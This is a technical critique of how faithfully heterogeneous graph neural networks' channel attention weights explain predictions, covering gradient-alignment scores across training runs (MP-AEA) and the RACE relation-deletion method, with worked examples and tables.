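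One of the paper's results shows how little stable predictions can mean. With adversarial training, a graph transformer on Amazon-CS had an F1 of 0.3744 both before and after the attack. Removing edges from the clean graph also had no effect, so the model had presumably learned to give every node the same label. Its attention weights changed about ten times as much under attack as the ordinary transformer's, without affecting its F1.

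A faithful explanation sometimes has to change when the graph changes. If an added edge switches a film's prediction from comedy to drama, the neighbours responsible may well be different. When weights are nearly uniform, a tiny perturbation can change their ranking while leaving the output almost the same. For example, two neighbours with weights of 0.034 and 0.032 may swap places.

Stability is still worth having when the changes come from noise in the explanation and not from the model. Yeh and colleagues show that moderately smoothing an explanation, by averaging it over similar inputs, can make it less sensitive and more faithful. Researchers have to measure faithfulness separately to know whether smoothing has improved it. But Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can do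 well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

Hu and colleagues also test changes to the graph. Variation between training runs is a separate issue. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that models designed to explain themselves give inconsistent explanations when trained with different seeds.

### Channel weights under noise and attack

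Neither the block-model theorems nor Hu and colleagues' experiments cover channel weights. The result about near-uniform weights is relevant to the neighbour weights inside each of HAN's channels, because HAN computes them with essentially the same formula as GAT. But for the channel weights, HAN first averages over neighbours and then averages the scores over all nodes, and both steps reduce noise.

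Channel weights could therefore be informative when neighbour weights are not. For example, the films with σ = 2 and equal neighbour weights could have a second channel, in which each film has 15 neighbours from each genre. The original channel's embeddings cluster around +0.67 and −0.67, while the new channel's cluster around zero. If HAN scores each film's embedding z as −10 × tanh(z + 1), the original channel gets about three quarters of the weight. The formula can favour the useful channel, although training might not find these parameters.

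The averaging also makes HAN's channel weights hard to disturb. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, an attack that changes the embeddings of m out of N films can change a channel's score by at most 2m/N times the sum of the absolute values in q, HAN's scoring vector. With 20 of 4,780 films affected in one channel and a sum of 10, the score moves by at most 0.084. A weight of 0.50 would then rise to at most about 0.52, even if the attack changed the predicted genre of all 20 films. Because this stability comes largely from HAN's design, it is poor evidence that the weights are faithful.

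An attack can reach more films through a hub, such as an actor who appears in hundreds of them. *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that adding a single edge from a target node to a hub can easily fool heterogeneous networks, and attributes this partly to their attention mechanism. These results concern the predictions. Researchers could also test the channel weights by adding such edges to one relation at a time and recording the weights, the predictions and the effect of deleting each channel before and after the attack.

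## Weights compared with gradient-based importance across 100 training runs

Disturbing a few nodes barely changes HAN's channel weights, but retraining the model with a different seed can change them. In *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, Jiang and colleagues used this variation for the most direct test so far of whether the weights explain what the model does. They trained HAN and a variant with 100 seeds on each of ACM, DBLP and IMDB. For every trained model, they recorded the channel weights and used gradients to estimate each meta-path's contribution. They then checked whether models that give a meta-path more weight also have a larger gradient-based estimate for it.

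The attention weights agreed with gradient-based importance in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was HAN on DBLP. But these results are weaker evidence about which relations a model relies on than they look, mainly because the gradient already contains the channel weight as a factor.

### Keeping the meta-paths apart

Most post-hoc explainers expect a graph with one type of edge. The easiest way to apply them to HAN is to merge its meta-path graphs into one, but this loses the distinction between relations that we want to explain. For example, *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* share an actor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a director, James Cameron, but a merged graph connects them with a single edge. If an explainer gives that edge a score of 0.9, we can't tell whether the model used the actor or the director. Deleting the edge doesn't help, because that removes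 both connections.

Jiang and colleagues propose a procedure called MetaXplain, which adapts existing explainers to such models without changing the models themselves. It sets three conditions:

- The explanation has a separate part for each meta-path. The link between the two *Terminator* films gets one score in the actor channel and another in the director channel.
- The explainer perturbs one channel at a time, and only in ways that fit the meta-path. It can drop a film from the actor channel or empty the channel completely, but it can't link two films that have no actor in common.
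- The explanation accounts for how the model combines the channels. The explainer can measure contributions before the weighted sum, or change one channel and leave the inputs to the others alone.

For the gradient method, this means giving each channel its own copy of the node features. HAN normally feeds the same plot words to both channels, so a gradient with respect to those words would mix the two channels' effects. With separate copies, we can measure how fast the loss changes when the words of *Terminator 2* change slightly in the actor channel only.

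### From gradients to an alignment score

Jiang and colleagues call their score Meta-Path Attention-Explanation Alignment, or MP-AEA. To compute it for a film v, they take the loss for the genre that the model predicts. In each channel p, they measure the length of the gradient for every film u around v and add up the lengths:

sₚ(v) = Σᵤ ‖∂L(v) / ∂xₚ(u)‖

Here L(v) is the loss for film v, and xₚ(u) is channel p's copy of film u's features. Suppose the gradients in the actor channel have lengths of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.06, and those in the director channel have lengths of 0.03 and 0.01, for a total of 0.04.

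The next step divides each total by the sum over channels, which gives this film shares of 0.6 for actors and 0.4 for directors. Another film might have totals of 6 and 14, which give shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Averaged over the two films, the actors' share is 0.45. Without the division, the second film would dominate and the actors' share would be 0.30. Gradients are tiny for films that the model classifies with near certainty, so the division keeps uncertain films from dominating the average. As a result, a film whose prediction hardly responds to small changes also counts as much as any other.

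Jiang and colleagues average these shares over all test nodes, which are 2,125 papers in ACM, 2,857 authors in DBLP and 2,339 films in IMDB. This gives each trained model one gradient share per channel to compare with that channel's weight.

The last step compares the runs. Suppose five seeds give these results (the numbers are invented).

| Run | Channel weight on actors | Gradient share of actors |
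|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Five runs make ten pairs. In nine of them, the run with the higher attention weight also has the higher gradient share; the exception is runs 2 and 3. Kendall's tau is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With 100 runs there are 4,950 pairs.

MP-AEA correlates a single meta-path's attention weight with its gradient share across many models. In the dispute over text models, Jain and Wallace instead correlated attention with gradients across the words of a text, within one model.

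### Results for HAN and HAN-GCN

The variant, HAN-GCN, uses a graph convolutional network inside each channel, so it has channel weights but no neighbour weights. Jiang and colleagues consider it a cleaner test, since HAN's performance may come partly from its choice of neighbours.

| Model and dataset | Kendall's tau | p-value for tau | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 0.439 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.618 |
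| HAN, DBLP | 0.053 | 0.432 | 0.069 |
| HAN, IMDB | 0.700 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.872 |
| HAN-GCN, ACM | 0.414 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.562 |
| HAN-GCN, DBLP | 0.601 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.793 |
| HAN-GCN, IMDB | 0.860 | 8 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.961 |

For HAN on IMDB, ranking runs by attention weight or by gradient share gives the same order for about 85% of pairs of runs. On DBLP the figure is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that attention is a stable proxy for a meta-path's importance on IMDB, but that attention and importance are decoupled for HAN on DBLP.

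The paper also states that alignment is generally stronger for HAN-GCN than for HAN across the datasets. This is true of DBLP and IMDB, but on ACM alignment was slightly lower for HAN-GCN by both measures. The ACM difference is too small to mean much.

The tiny p-values show only that the correlations aren't zero. With 100 runs, even a tau of about 0.13 is significant at the 5% level. Jiang and colleagues give only one sentence to the important caveat that MP-AEA measures consistency, "not necessarily correctness".

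### What a correlation across runs can miss

Each of the three datasets has two meta-paths. The two channel weights add up to one, and so do the two gradient shares, so each trained model gives only one independent weight and one independent share. The experiment therefore can't show how well attention ranks three relations, let alone the 133 in the museum graph.

In all five invented runs, actors have more than half of the channel weight but less than half of the gradient share. If the gradient measures importance correctly, attention ranks the wrong relation first in every run, even though tau is 0.8.

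This is possible because MP-AEA, unusually, compares models with each other. It tests whether a model that gives actors more weight than other models do also has a larger gradient share for actors than other models do. Someone with one trained model wants to know whether it relies more on actors or on directors, so for most users it would be more helpful to know in how many of the 100 models the two measures put the same channel first.

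Tau can also be zero when the two measures nearly agree. Suppose the weights in five runs are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and the gradient shares are 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81. The two measures never differ by more than 0.03, and the same channel ranks first on both in every run. But tau is zero because five of the ten pairs of runs are in the same order on both measures and five are in the opposite order.

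HAN may have learned nearly the same weights on DBLP in every run, in which case random noise in the gradients could easily hide any relationship between the weights and gradient-based importance. This seems quite plausible, because the path through conferences is so closely tied to the labels that training would tend to favour it every time. The p-value of 0.432 therefore isn't proof of decoupling, although 100 runs are enough to rule out a strong correlation (the 95% interval for tau is roughly −0.08 to 0.19). Jiang and colleagues plot the average channel weights with their standard deviations, and the narrower the spread for HAN on DBLP, the weaker the case for decoupling.

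Tau also doesn't measure how large the differences between runs are. On IMDB, HAN-GCN's weights collapsed towards a single meta-path. If that meta-path's weight stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 in every run, a tau of 0.86 would reflect differences too small to matter.

Alternatively, the runs might have collapsed onto different paths. If half settled on actors and half on directors, and the gradient share followed the same split, tau would be about 0.5 even if weights and shares were unrelated within each half. That result would at least be meaningful, since the gradient would confirm which path each model had settled on.

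### The channel weight is part of the gradient

We should expect some positive correlation even if the weights are a poor guide to reliance. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the gradient exactly for a text classifier with one attention layer. With a single set of attention weights, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector of word t is

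αₜ × [Vᵀk + (k · (vₜ − v̄) / √d) Kᵀq]

Here αₜ is the word's attention weight, vₜ is the vector that the weight multiplies, v̄ is the weighted average of those vectors over the text, and k holds the classifier's coefficients. V and K are matrices of learned parameters, q is the query that the model compares with each word, and d is the length of q. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of changing the word. The second term is there because changing the word also changes its attention weight. Both are multiplied by αₜ.

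Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention correlates with gradients. They warn that it may not hold for deeper networks, or for every way of condensing a gradient into one number.

The same factor appears in HAN. Channel p's copy of the features can affect the loss through the embedding zₚ, which HAN multiplies by βₚ. It can also affect the loss through the channel's score, and the loss changes with that score at the rate βₚ(dₚ − d̄), as we saw when working out how training adjusts the weights. So the whole gradient for channel p is βₚ times something else. If gₚ is the channel's total gradient divided by βₚ, the two gradient shares for a film satisfy

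share of A / share of B = (β_A / β_B) × (g_A / g_B)

When g_A and g_B are equal, the gradient shares are identical to the channel weights. If that were true in every run, tau would be 1 regardless of the effect of deleting a channel.

The earlier example with two channels shows how misleading this could be. With the weights held fixed, the output changes by 0.80 per unit change in channel A's embedding and by 0.20 per unit change in channel B's, so the gradient agrees perfectly with attention. But if we keep the old weights, deleting B changes the output twice as much as deleting A. The gradient and the attention weights both rank the two channels in the wrong order because neither accounts for the size of the embeddings.

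We can estimate how much correlation the shared factor produces by itself. Suppose that log(β_A/β_B) and log(g_A/g_B) vary independently from run to run, each with a normal distribution, and that all films in a model are alike. Tau then depends only on how much log(g_A/g_B) varies compared with log(β_A/β_B).

| Standard deviation of log(g_A/g_B), relative to that of log(β_A/β_B) | Expected tau |
|---|---|
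| One quarter | 0.84 |
| One half | 0.70 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.30 |
| Twelve times | 0.05 |

This rough calculation suggests that zero is the wrong baseline. We would get the two ACM results, 0.439 and 0.414, if the rest of the gradient were unrelated to the weights and varied slightly more than they did. We would get even the 0.700 for HAN on IMDB if the rest of the gradient were unrelated to the weights and varied half as much.

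The near-zero result for HAN on DBLP needs explaining. Either the weights varied very little compared with the rest of the gradient, or the rest of the gradient tended to fall as the weight rose, so that the two cancelled. Only cancellation would be decoupling in an interesting sense, because it would mean that training had compensated for a larger weight on a path by making the model less sensitive to that path's features.

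The formula also offers a simple reason why alignment was stronger for HAN-GCN on DBLP and IMDB. HAN's gradients pass through its neighbour attention, which can differ from run to run and so adds variation to g_A/g_B. HAN-GCN has no neighbour attention, so its gradient shares could follow its channel weights more closely even if those weights were no more faithful than HAN's.

The gradient method may weaken the relationship between attention weights and gradient-based importance in both models. It extracts the part of the graph around each test node and runs the model on that part. Unless the code keeps the original channel weights, HAN would compute somewhat different ones on this smaller graph, because it averages its channel scores over all the nodes it receives. The gradient shares would then be based on different weights from those they are compared with.

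### How good the gradient is as a reference

Jiang and colleagues checked their explainers against random choices. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard in their benchmark of twelve graph methods, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. The parts of a graph that an attribution picks out must support the prediction better than random parts do.

The table compares the nodes that the gradient ranks highest with randomly chosen nodes. The retention columns give 1 − Fidelity− and the deletion columns give Fidelity+, both in percent. Higher is better in every column.

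| Model and dataset | Retention, gradient | Retention, random | Deletion, gradient | Deletion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 97.6 | 89.2 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| HAN-GCN, ACM | 93.0 | 75.2 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| HAN, DBLP | 94.4 | 82.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| HAN-GCN, DBLP | 93.6 | 93.6 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

These are averages over five seeds. All the fidelity scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each run counted changed labels among 100 nodes. Differences of about a point are therefore probably noise.

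Selecting nodes by gradient clearly beat random selection in the first three rows and for HAN on IMDB, where it scored 82.0 against 63.4 on retention and 35.2 against 11.0 on deletion. For HAN-GCN on DBLP, it did no better than random selection. Keeping the nodes ranked highest by gradient preserved the same number of predictions as keeping random nodes, and gave a lower macro-F1, 84.9 against 87.7.

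On DBLP, HAN-GCN's weights had a tau of 0.601 with the gradient-based reference, but that reference couldn't beat random selection. HAN's reference could, yet HAN's weights had almost no correlation with it. These results illustrate why agreement between explanation methods shouldn't count as evaluation without a proper ground truth. Neely et al. reached that conclusion in work on text models, as Lopardo et al. recount.

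The tests in the table concern individual nodes, but MP-AEA uses only the gradient's total for each channel. A method could rank the authors inside a channel badly and still estimate correctly how much the channel matters, or rank them well and get the total wrong. The node tests therefore neither validate nor refute the totals used in MP-AEA.

The choice of explainer matters a good deal. For HAN-GCN on DBLP, GNNExplainer scored 71.6 on retention, far worse than the 93.2 for a random selection of edges and features. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to GNNExplainer learning gradual weights for the edges, while the test keeps or removes each edge completely. GNNShap, which estimates the Shapley value of each edge in one channel with the other channels fixed, had a deletion score of 11.6 on the same models, against 6.6 for random edges. It would have been a better reference there,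 but it needs thousands of sampled combinations of edges for each node, which would take a lot of computation across 100 seeds.

Occlusion would take much less computation. Jiang and colleagues define it as an alternative way to score a channel, but use gradients by default. Blanking each of two channels in 100 models for each of six combinations takes 1,200 extra passes through small networks. The correlation across runs would still be positive by default, because the effect of deleting a channel while keeping the old weights also includes the channel's weight as a factor. However, the occlusion scores would directly show how often removing the channel with the larger weight changes the output more than removing the other.

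### Retraining on the nodes that the gradient selects

Jiang and colleagues also used the gradient ranking to shrink the graph. They kept only the top-ranked nodes around each node to be classified. They then compared the original model on the full graph, the original model on the reduced graph, and a new model trained on the reduced graph with the same settings.

For HAN on ACM, both scores on the reduced graph stayed close to the original, even with most of the surrounding nodes removed. HAN on DBLP behaved similarly. HAN-GCN was more sensitive. On ACM, its score fell as more nodes were removed, but retraining brought it back to near the original level. On IMDB, its score also fell clearly, but the retrained model sometimes did better than the original on the full graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest that removing weakly relevant neighbours reduces noise.

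Where the original model did badly on the reduced graph but the new one did well, the likely cause was that the input was unfamiliar to the original. Jiang and colleagues rightly point out this weakness of tests without retraining.

It is less clear that using the gradient caused the improvement on IMDB. The paper compares the reduced graphs with the full graph, but not with random reductions of the same size. Macro-F1 on IMDB is only about 0.5, and in such a noisy dataset random reductions might also help.

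The selection could also leak the original model's predictions. The gradients come from the loss for the class that the original model predicts, so the remaining nodes may differ systematically between, say, films it classifies as comedies and films it classifies as dramas. A new model could learn to use this difference to reproduce those predictions.

Like other retraining tests, the experiment measures usefulness, and it doesn't involve the channel weights. Jiang and colleagues conclude from it only that a meta-path can contain useful information even when the attention weights don't reflect it.

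### Forcing the channel weights

In the remaining experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed the channel weights. They put all the weight on one meta-path, then all on the other, then half on each, and compared the macro-F1 scores with those from the learned weights. On ACM and DBLP, putting all the weight on the better path scored nearly as high as the learned weights, while putting it all on the other path scored much lower.

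Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether they changed the weights in trained models or trained new models with the weights fixed. If they changed trained models, the experiment is close to the deletion test that most papers on HAN lack, since a weight of 1 on directors gives the same output as deleting the actor channel and running the softmax again. If they trained new models, the experiment measures only usefulness. They describe the results in terms of "empirical utility", which suggests they are mainly interested in usefulness. In either case, macro-F1 would be an incomplete measure of reliance, because predictions that become correct can offset those that become wrong.

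On IMDB, HAN-GCN had a higher macro-F1 with equal weights than with its learned weights, which had concentrated on one path. Jiang and colleagues conclude that attention can put too much weight on one channel, so that the model misses complementary evidence in the other. Jin and colleagues report a similar result on IMDB, where their HAN also favoured one path and did no better than with equal weights.

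HAN-GCN on IMDB also has the highest alignment of any combination, at 0.860. The two findings are compatible because a model can rely mostly on one path even if the other is useful. If the weights are 0.98 on directors and 0.02 on actors, the actor channel adds much less to the class scores, unless its contribution before weighting is about 50 times as large.

The forced weights don't show how much a trained model's individual predictions depend on each path. Measuring that requires keeping the parameters fixed and recording each output, as Yao and Zhao do when they delete whole relations from a frozen model.

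## Deleting whole relations to find which ones a prediction depends on

In RACE, Yao and Zhao apply the deletion test to whole relations without reading the model's weights. For each node, the method tries deleting every combination of relations and returns the smallest one that changes the predicted class. For most of the nodes they tested, no deletion changed the predicted class.

### Searching every combination

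Yao and Zhao first train a model and freeze its parameters. They then explain the predictions for test nodes that the model classified correctly. With K relations there are 2^K combinations, counting the empty one. RACE deletes each combination from the graph and runs the model once, which gives new predictions for all nodes together. For each node, it computes

margin = p(original class) − p(strongest other class)

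A deletion flips the prediction if the margin falls to zero or below. If several combinations of relations do this when deleted, RACE returns the one with the fewest relations. It breaks ties by choosing the combination whose deletion removes the smallest share of the edges near the node, and then the one that leaves the lowest margin. If no combination flips the prediction, RACE reports that.

Suppose a model classifies a film as a comedy or a drama by adding contributions from the film's plot description, films with the same actors and films with the same directors. A positive total means comedy. We can delete the same-actor relation, the same-director relation or both.

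| Film | Plot | Actors | Directors | Total | Without actors | Without directors | Without both | RACE's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors decide | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | actors |
| Either relation is enough | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | both |
| Both relations are needed | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 | the one with fewer edges |
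| The relations disagree | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | actors |
| The plot is enough | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | none |

When the relations disagree, deleting the actors changes the prediction from comedy to drama, but deleting both the actors and the directors leaves it at comedy. Without the actors, the prediction follows the directors' other films, which suggest drama. Without the directors too, only the plot is left, and it suggests comedy. A search that deleted both relations first and then examined only the films whose label changed would miss this case.

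When a prediction needs both the actor and director relations, deleting either one flips it. Actors have the larger effect, but RACE returns directors if the film has fewer director edges than actor edges nearby. RACE selects the relation that flips the prediction with the fewest deleted edges, which may not be the relation with the greatest influence.

Real models are not additive like this one. In Yao and Zhao's model, each layer normalises the sum of the contributions, so deleting one relation also rescales the remaining contributions. RACE needs no separate correction for this because it runs the complete model on every combination of relations.

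### How many predictions can be flipped

Yao and Zhao trained ten models with different seeds on each of three graphs of research papers. Their version of ACM has 14 classes, based on publication venues. The ogbn-mag graph is a sample of 30,000 papers from 20 venues. The third graph comes from the Cora citation network and has a second relation that links papers that share a neighbour.

| | ACM | Cora-derived | ogbn-mag |
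|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that some deletion flips | 18.2% | 33.7% | 16.7% |
| Flipped by deleting the more influential relation | 15.0% (co-authors) | 20.8% (common neighbours) | 13.0% (citations) |
| Flipped by deleting the other relation | 3.3% (keywords) | 13.0% (citations) | 3.2% (co-authors) |
| Average number of relations in the answer | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Agreement between seeds | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

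On ACM and ogbn-mag, more than four out of five correct predictions stay the same whichever relations are deleted. When a prediction does change, deleting one relation is usually enough. An average of 1.07 deleted relations means that only 7% of the changed predictions require deleting both, or about 1.3% of all correct predictions on ACM. Few of the changes here therefore involve relations that can substitute for each other, which are in principle a serious concern for deletion tests.

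More often, the relations disagree. Deleting both relations flips about 14% of the correct predictions on ACM, while the best choice of deletion flips 18%. The remaining 4% flip when one relation is deleted and flip back when both are. About 86% of the correct predictions stay correct when every edge in the graph is deleted, so the words in those papers are enough to make the prediction.

These shares depend on the model as well as the data. When deleting whole relations doesn't flip a prediction, RACE also tries deleting selected edges. With this step included, RACE flipped 22% of the correct ACM predictions from Yao and Zhao's own model, 26% from HAN, and 79% from R-GCN, which has no attention. Yao and Zhao attribute the high figure to R-GCN's simpler aggregation.

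The relations identified by deletion also vary by class. On ogbn-mag, citations make up 68% to 100% of them in eight of the venues, while co-authorship makes up 31% to 60% in five others.

When RACE answers "co-authorship", deleting only a few co-authorship edges can also be enough to flip the prediction. Once RACE has found which relations to delete, it puts their edges back one at a time for as long as the prediction stays flipped. For one ACM paper, deleting a single co-authorship edge, out of 87 edges nearby, was enough to flip the prediction. On average, RACE's answers for ACM involve deleting 57% of the nearby edges at first and about 11% after edges are put back.

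One relation dominates the answers, so much of the agreement between seeds could be due to chance. If the figures cover papers with an answer in both runs, matching the answers at random would give agreement of about 0.6 to 0.7 on ACM, 0.6 on ogbn-mag and a little over 0.4 on the Cora-derived graph. Yao and Zhao report a second set of agreement figures, in which ACM has 0.89 instead of 0.78, and don't explain the difference.

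### Weights always name a leader

Unlike softmax weights, RACE can show that a prediction depends on none of the relations. Softmax weights always add up to one, so one relation ranks highest even when the model relies on none.

Yao and Zhao found that RACE flipped only 26% of HAN's correct predictions on ACM, 31% on the Cora-derived graph and 18% on ogbn-mag, even when it could delete selected edges as well as whole relations. For the remaining predictions, at least two thirds on every graph, no deletion of relations changes the predicted class. Someone reading the channel weights would still name a most important relation for each of these predictions.

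For the film whose plot is enough for the prediction, the channel weights might be 0.9 for actors and 0.1 for directors. These weights could compare the two relations fairly, since actors contribute nine times as much as directors. But they don't compare either relation with the plot, which contributes twice as much as both together.

### What the flip criterion misses

Actors contribute 0.9 to the prediction for the film whose relations disagree, and the same amount for the film whose plot alone is enough. RACE identifies actors for the first film but returns no relations for the second, because whether deleting a relation flips a prediction depends on how close it was to flipping as well as on how much the relation contributes.

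Yao and Zhao sorted the ACM predictions by margin into ten equal groups. RACE flipped 69% of the predictions in the group with the smallest margins and 1.5% in the group with the largest. They see this as a strength, because explanations matter most for uncertain predictions. But it also makes an answer of "none" weak evidence that the model ignores its relations. One ACM paper with this answer had a margin of 0.83. If deleting co-authorship had cut that margin to 0.05, the answer would still have been "none".

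RACE already computes the margin after every deletion, so it would be simple to report the change in margin for each relation. This would show which relations affect the model's confidence but not its prediction.

A prediction can depend on particular edges even when deleting whole relations doesn't flip it. Deleting a whole relation removes both edges that support the prediction and edges that oppose it, and their effects can cancel. On the Cora-derived graph, deleting selected edges flipped another 14.7% of the correct predictions. CF², an earlier method that learns which edges to delete, flipped 45% on the same graph in one run and 69% in another that differed only in its random ordering.

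The node's own features bypass every relation in this model, and RACE never changes them. On ACM, the model seems to rely mostly on these features. Yao and Zhao's model classified 56% of the papers correctly, and a version that merged the two relations into one did only 3.4 points worse. Graph convolutional and attention networks without the direct route for a paper's own features reached 23%. These networks may differ from the model in other ways, but the gap fits the finding that most predictions stay the same when all edges are removed. ACM is therefore a poor dataset for learning how models use relations, even with a good method.

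Yao and Zhao apply RACE only to correct predictions. The model's accuracy is 56%, so 44% of the test papers go unexplained. The search would work equally well on those papers, and a user might well want to know which relation led to the wrong prediction.

RACE doesn't renormalise attention after a deletion. This makes no difference when it deletes a whole relation from Yao and Zhao's own model, which has no softmax across relations. It does matter when RACE puts back individual edges, and it would matter in HAN if the channel weights stayed fixed. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that some explainers use one way of altering the model and the evaluator then uses another. RACE uses the same kind of deletion to find its answers and to check them, so it guarantees that the prediction will flip only under that kind of deletion.

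The deletions are also large. On ogbn-mag, the relations that RACE identifies contain an average of 84% of the edges near the node. A model that wasn't trained on such sparse neighbourhoods might change its prediction for that reason alone, a problem *GInX-Eval* describes for smaller deletions. Yao and Zhao's random baseline deletes only about 5% of the edges, so it doesn't show how many predictions would change if 84% of the nearby edges were deleted at random.

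The number of combinations doubles with each added relation. Testing every combination of ten relations took about ten seconds. At the same speed, 20 relations would take about three hours, and the 133 relations in the museum graph would need roughly 10^40 runs of the model. Deleting those 133 only singly and in pairs is feasible, at 8,911 runs. With so many relations, though, groups of three or more may be able to replace one another, and a search limited to pairs would miss them.

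### A test with a known generating relation

Yao and Zhao also tested RACE on artificial graphs where they knew how the labels arose. Each graph has 400 nodes with random features. A node's label depends on the average features of its neighbours in one relation, called the generating relation. A second relation duplicates this information, a third is linked to the label only in the training data, and any others are noise.

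They ask separately whether RACE returns the relation that generated the labels and whether it returns the relation the model relies on. This distinction is useful because a trained model may not rely on the relation that generated the labels. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same warning and offers a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations.

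| Number of relations | RACE returns the generating relation | Search ordered by effect | One relation picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 29% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% | 10% |

Yao and Zhao report that the two success rates are equal for up to ten relations, and conclude that the model relies on the generating relation and that RACE recovers it. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. If the rates are equal, RACE returns the relation the model relies on only 53%, 29% and 15% of the time, about one and a half times as often as a random pick would. The paper doesn't describe an independent way to establish which relation the model relies on, so it isn't clear what the second rate measures.

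The simpler searches in the table consider relations in order of their effect and find the generating relation more often than RACE does. Yao and Zhao explain that when deleting either the generating relation or a noise relation would flip a prediction, RACE selects the one with fewer edges nearby, which is often the noise relation. This also happened with the film that needed both relations.

RACE runs the model with its answer deleted and observes the prediction flip, so artificial data isn't needed to prove that the deletion has this effect. Testing is needed to establish whether the smallest deletion that flips the prediction identifies the relation with the greatest effect, and these results suggest that it often doesn't.

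In a harder version, the label depends on two relations jointly. The model's accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among four classes, and RACE returned those relations 2% of the time. Yao and Zhao reasonably attribute the low rate to the model, which had not learned the rule. But they report that RACE returned the relation the model relies on 20% of the time, so the search evidently still named relations for some nodes. Those answers can be correct about the model without being informative about the data.

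### Gradients and random edges in a 2026 benchmark

Deleting relations is one way to get a reference score for checking attention weights, and computing gradients is another. Jiang and colleagues used gradients in their comparison across 100 training runs, but the benchmark by Guo and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about using them.

One study tested gradient explanations for eight kinds of graph model on eight datasets. For each node, it used gradients to rank the edges within two steps. It removed the top 10% to measure necessity, then separately removed all the other edges to measure sufficiency, and combined the two effects in a harmonic mean. The final figure is the gradient's score minus the score of randomly chosen edges, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

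GFT (31.3), GraphSAGE (27.2) and GIT (24.3) had averages well above those of the other five models, which were 14 or less. GFT and GIT are pretrained on several graphs, while GraphSAGE is an older network without attention. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few methods produce gradient explanations that consistently beat random edges. Their tables support a milder conclusion, since all eight averages are above zero. Gradients usually did better than chance, but often not by much, and the margin varied greatly between models.

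A ranking of edges can score near zero because the ranking is poor or because the model hardly uses the graph. The second was true of a graph attention network on Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers. Ranking edges by gradient scored only 0.2 higher than choosing them at random. But removing the top edges lowered the model's confidence by just 0.1 percentage points, and removing all the others had no measurable effect, so no ranking could have scored well. RACE returns "none" in such cases.

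The way edges are scored may also make gradients less accurate at identifying which edges matter. Guo and colleagues score an edge by adding up the gradients for the features of the two nodes it connects. An edge between two influential nodes therefore ranks high even if the edge itself contributes nothing to the prediction.

Other studies have found similar results. *GInX-Eval* found that many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, did no better than a random choice of edges once the model had adapted to the reduced graphs. In the additive hypergraph model of Feng and colleagues, ranking features by their contributions beat ranking them by gradient times input, clearly on two datasets and by less on a third.

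None of these tests examined the total gradient for a whole relation, which might be more reliable than the ranking of single edges. But the results mean that agreement between attention weights and gradients isn't evidence that a network relies on a relation unless deletion tests support it.

### Comparing the weights with the deletions

Yao and Zhao's model has a learned weight λᵣ for each relation, and they record what happens when their search deletes each relation. Comparing the two would test the weights directly, but Yao and Zhao don't do this in the main text or the appendices, and nobody else has reported it yet.

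HAN would be the best model to start with, because its channel weights are the ones people usually interpret. In Yao and Zhao's model, λᵣ can be rescaled without changing any prediction, so the test should use the size of the whole weighted message instead.

For each node, researchers would delete one relation at a time from the frozen model and record the change in margin, once with the old channel weights and once with recomputed ones. They would then count how often the relation with the largest weight also causes the largest change. For comparison, they would also need to delete the same number of nearby edges at random, as in the test proposed for the museum graph.

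The count needs a demanding baseline because HAN gives every node the same channel weights, so on ACM it could match most of RACE's answers simply by giving co-authorship the larger weight in every run. With two relations, it has an even chance of doing that by luck. Yao and Zhao's version of ogbn-mag, which adds links for shared fields of study and shared institutions, would be a better test because it has four relations to rank. There, 27% of the correct predictions flip under at least one deletion, compared with 17% when there are two relations.

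It would also help to compare models trained with different seeds, as Jiang and colleagues did with gradients, and check whether deleting citations changes the margins more in models that give citations more weight. Deletions with recomputed weights would be more informative here, because the effect of a deletion with the old weights includes the channel weight as a factor, just as the gradient does. RACE already runs the model on every combination of relations, so the only extra work would be saving the weights and margins.
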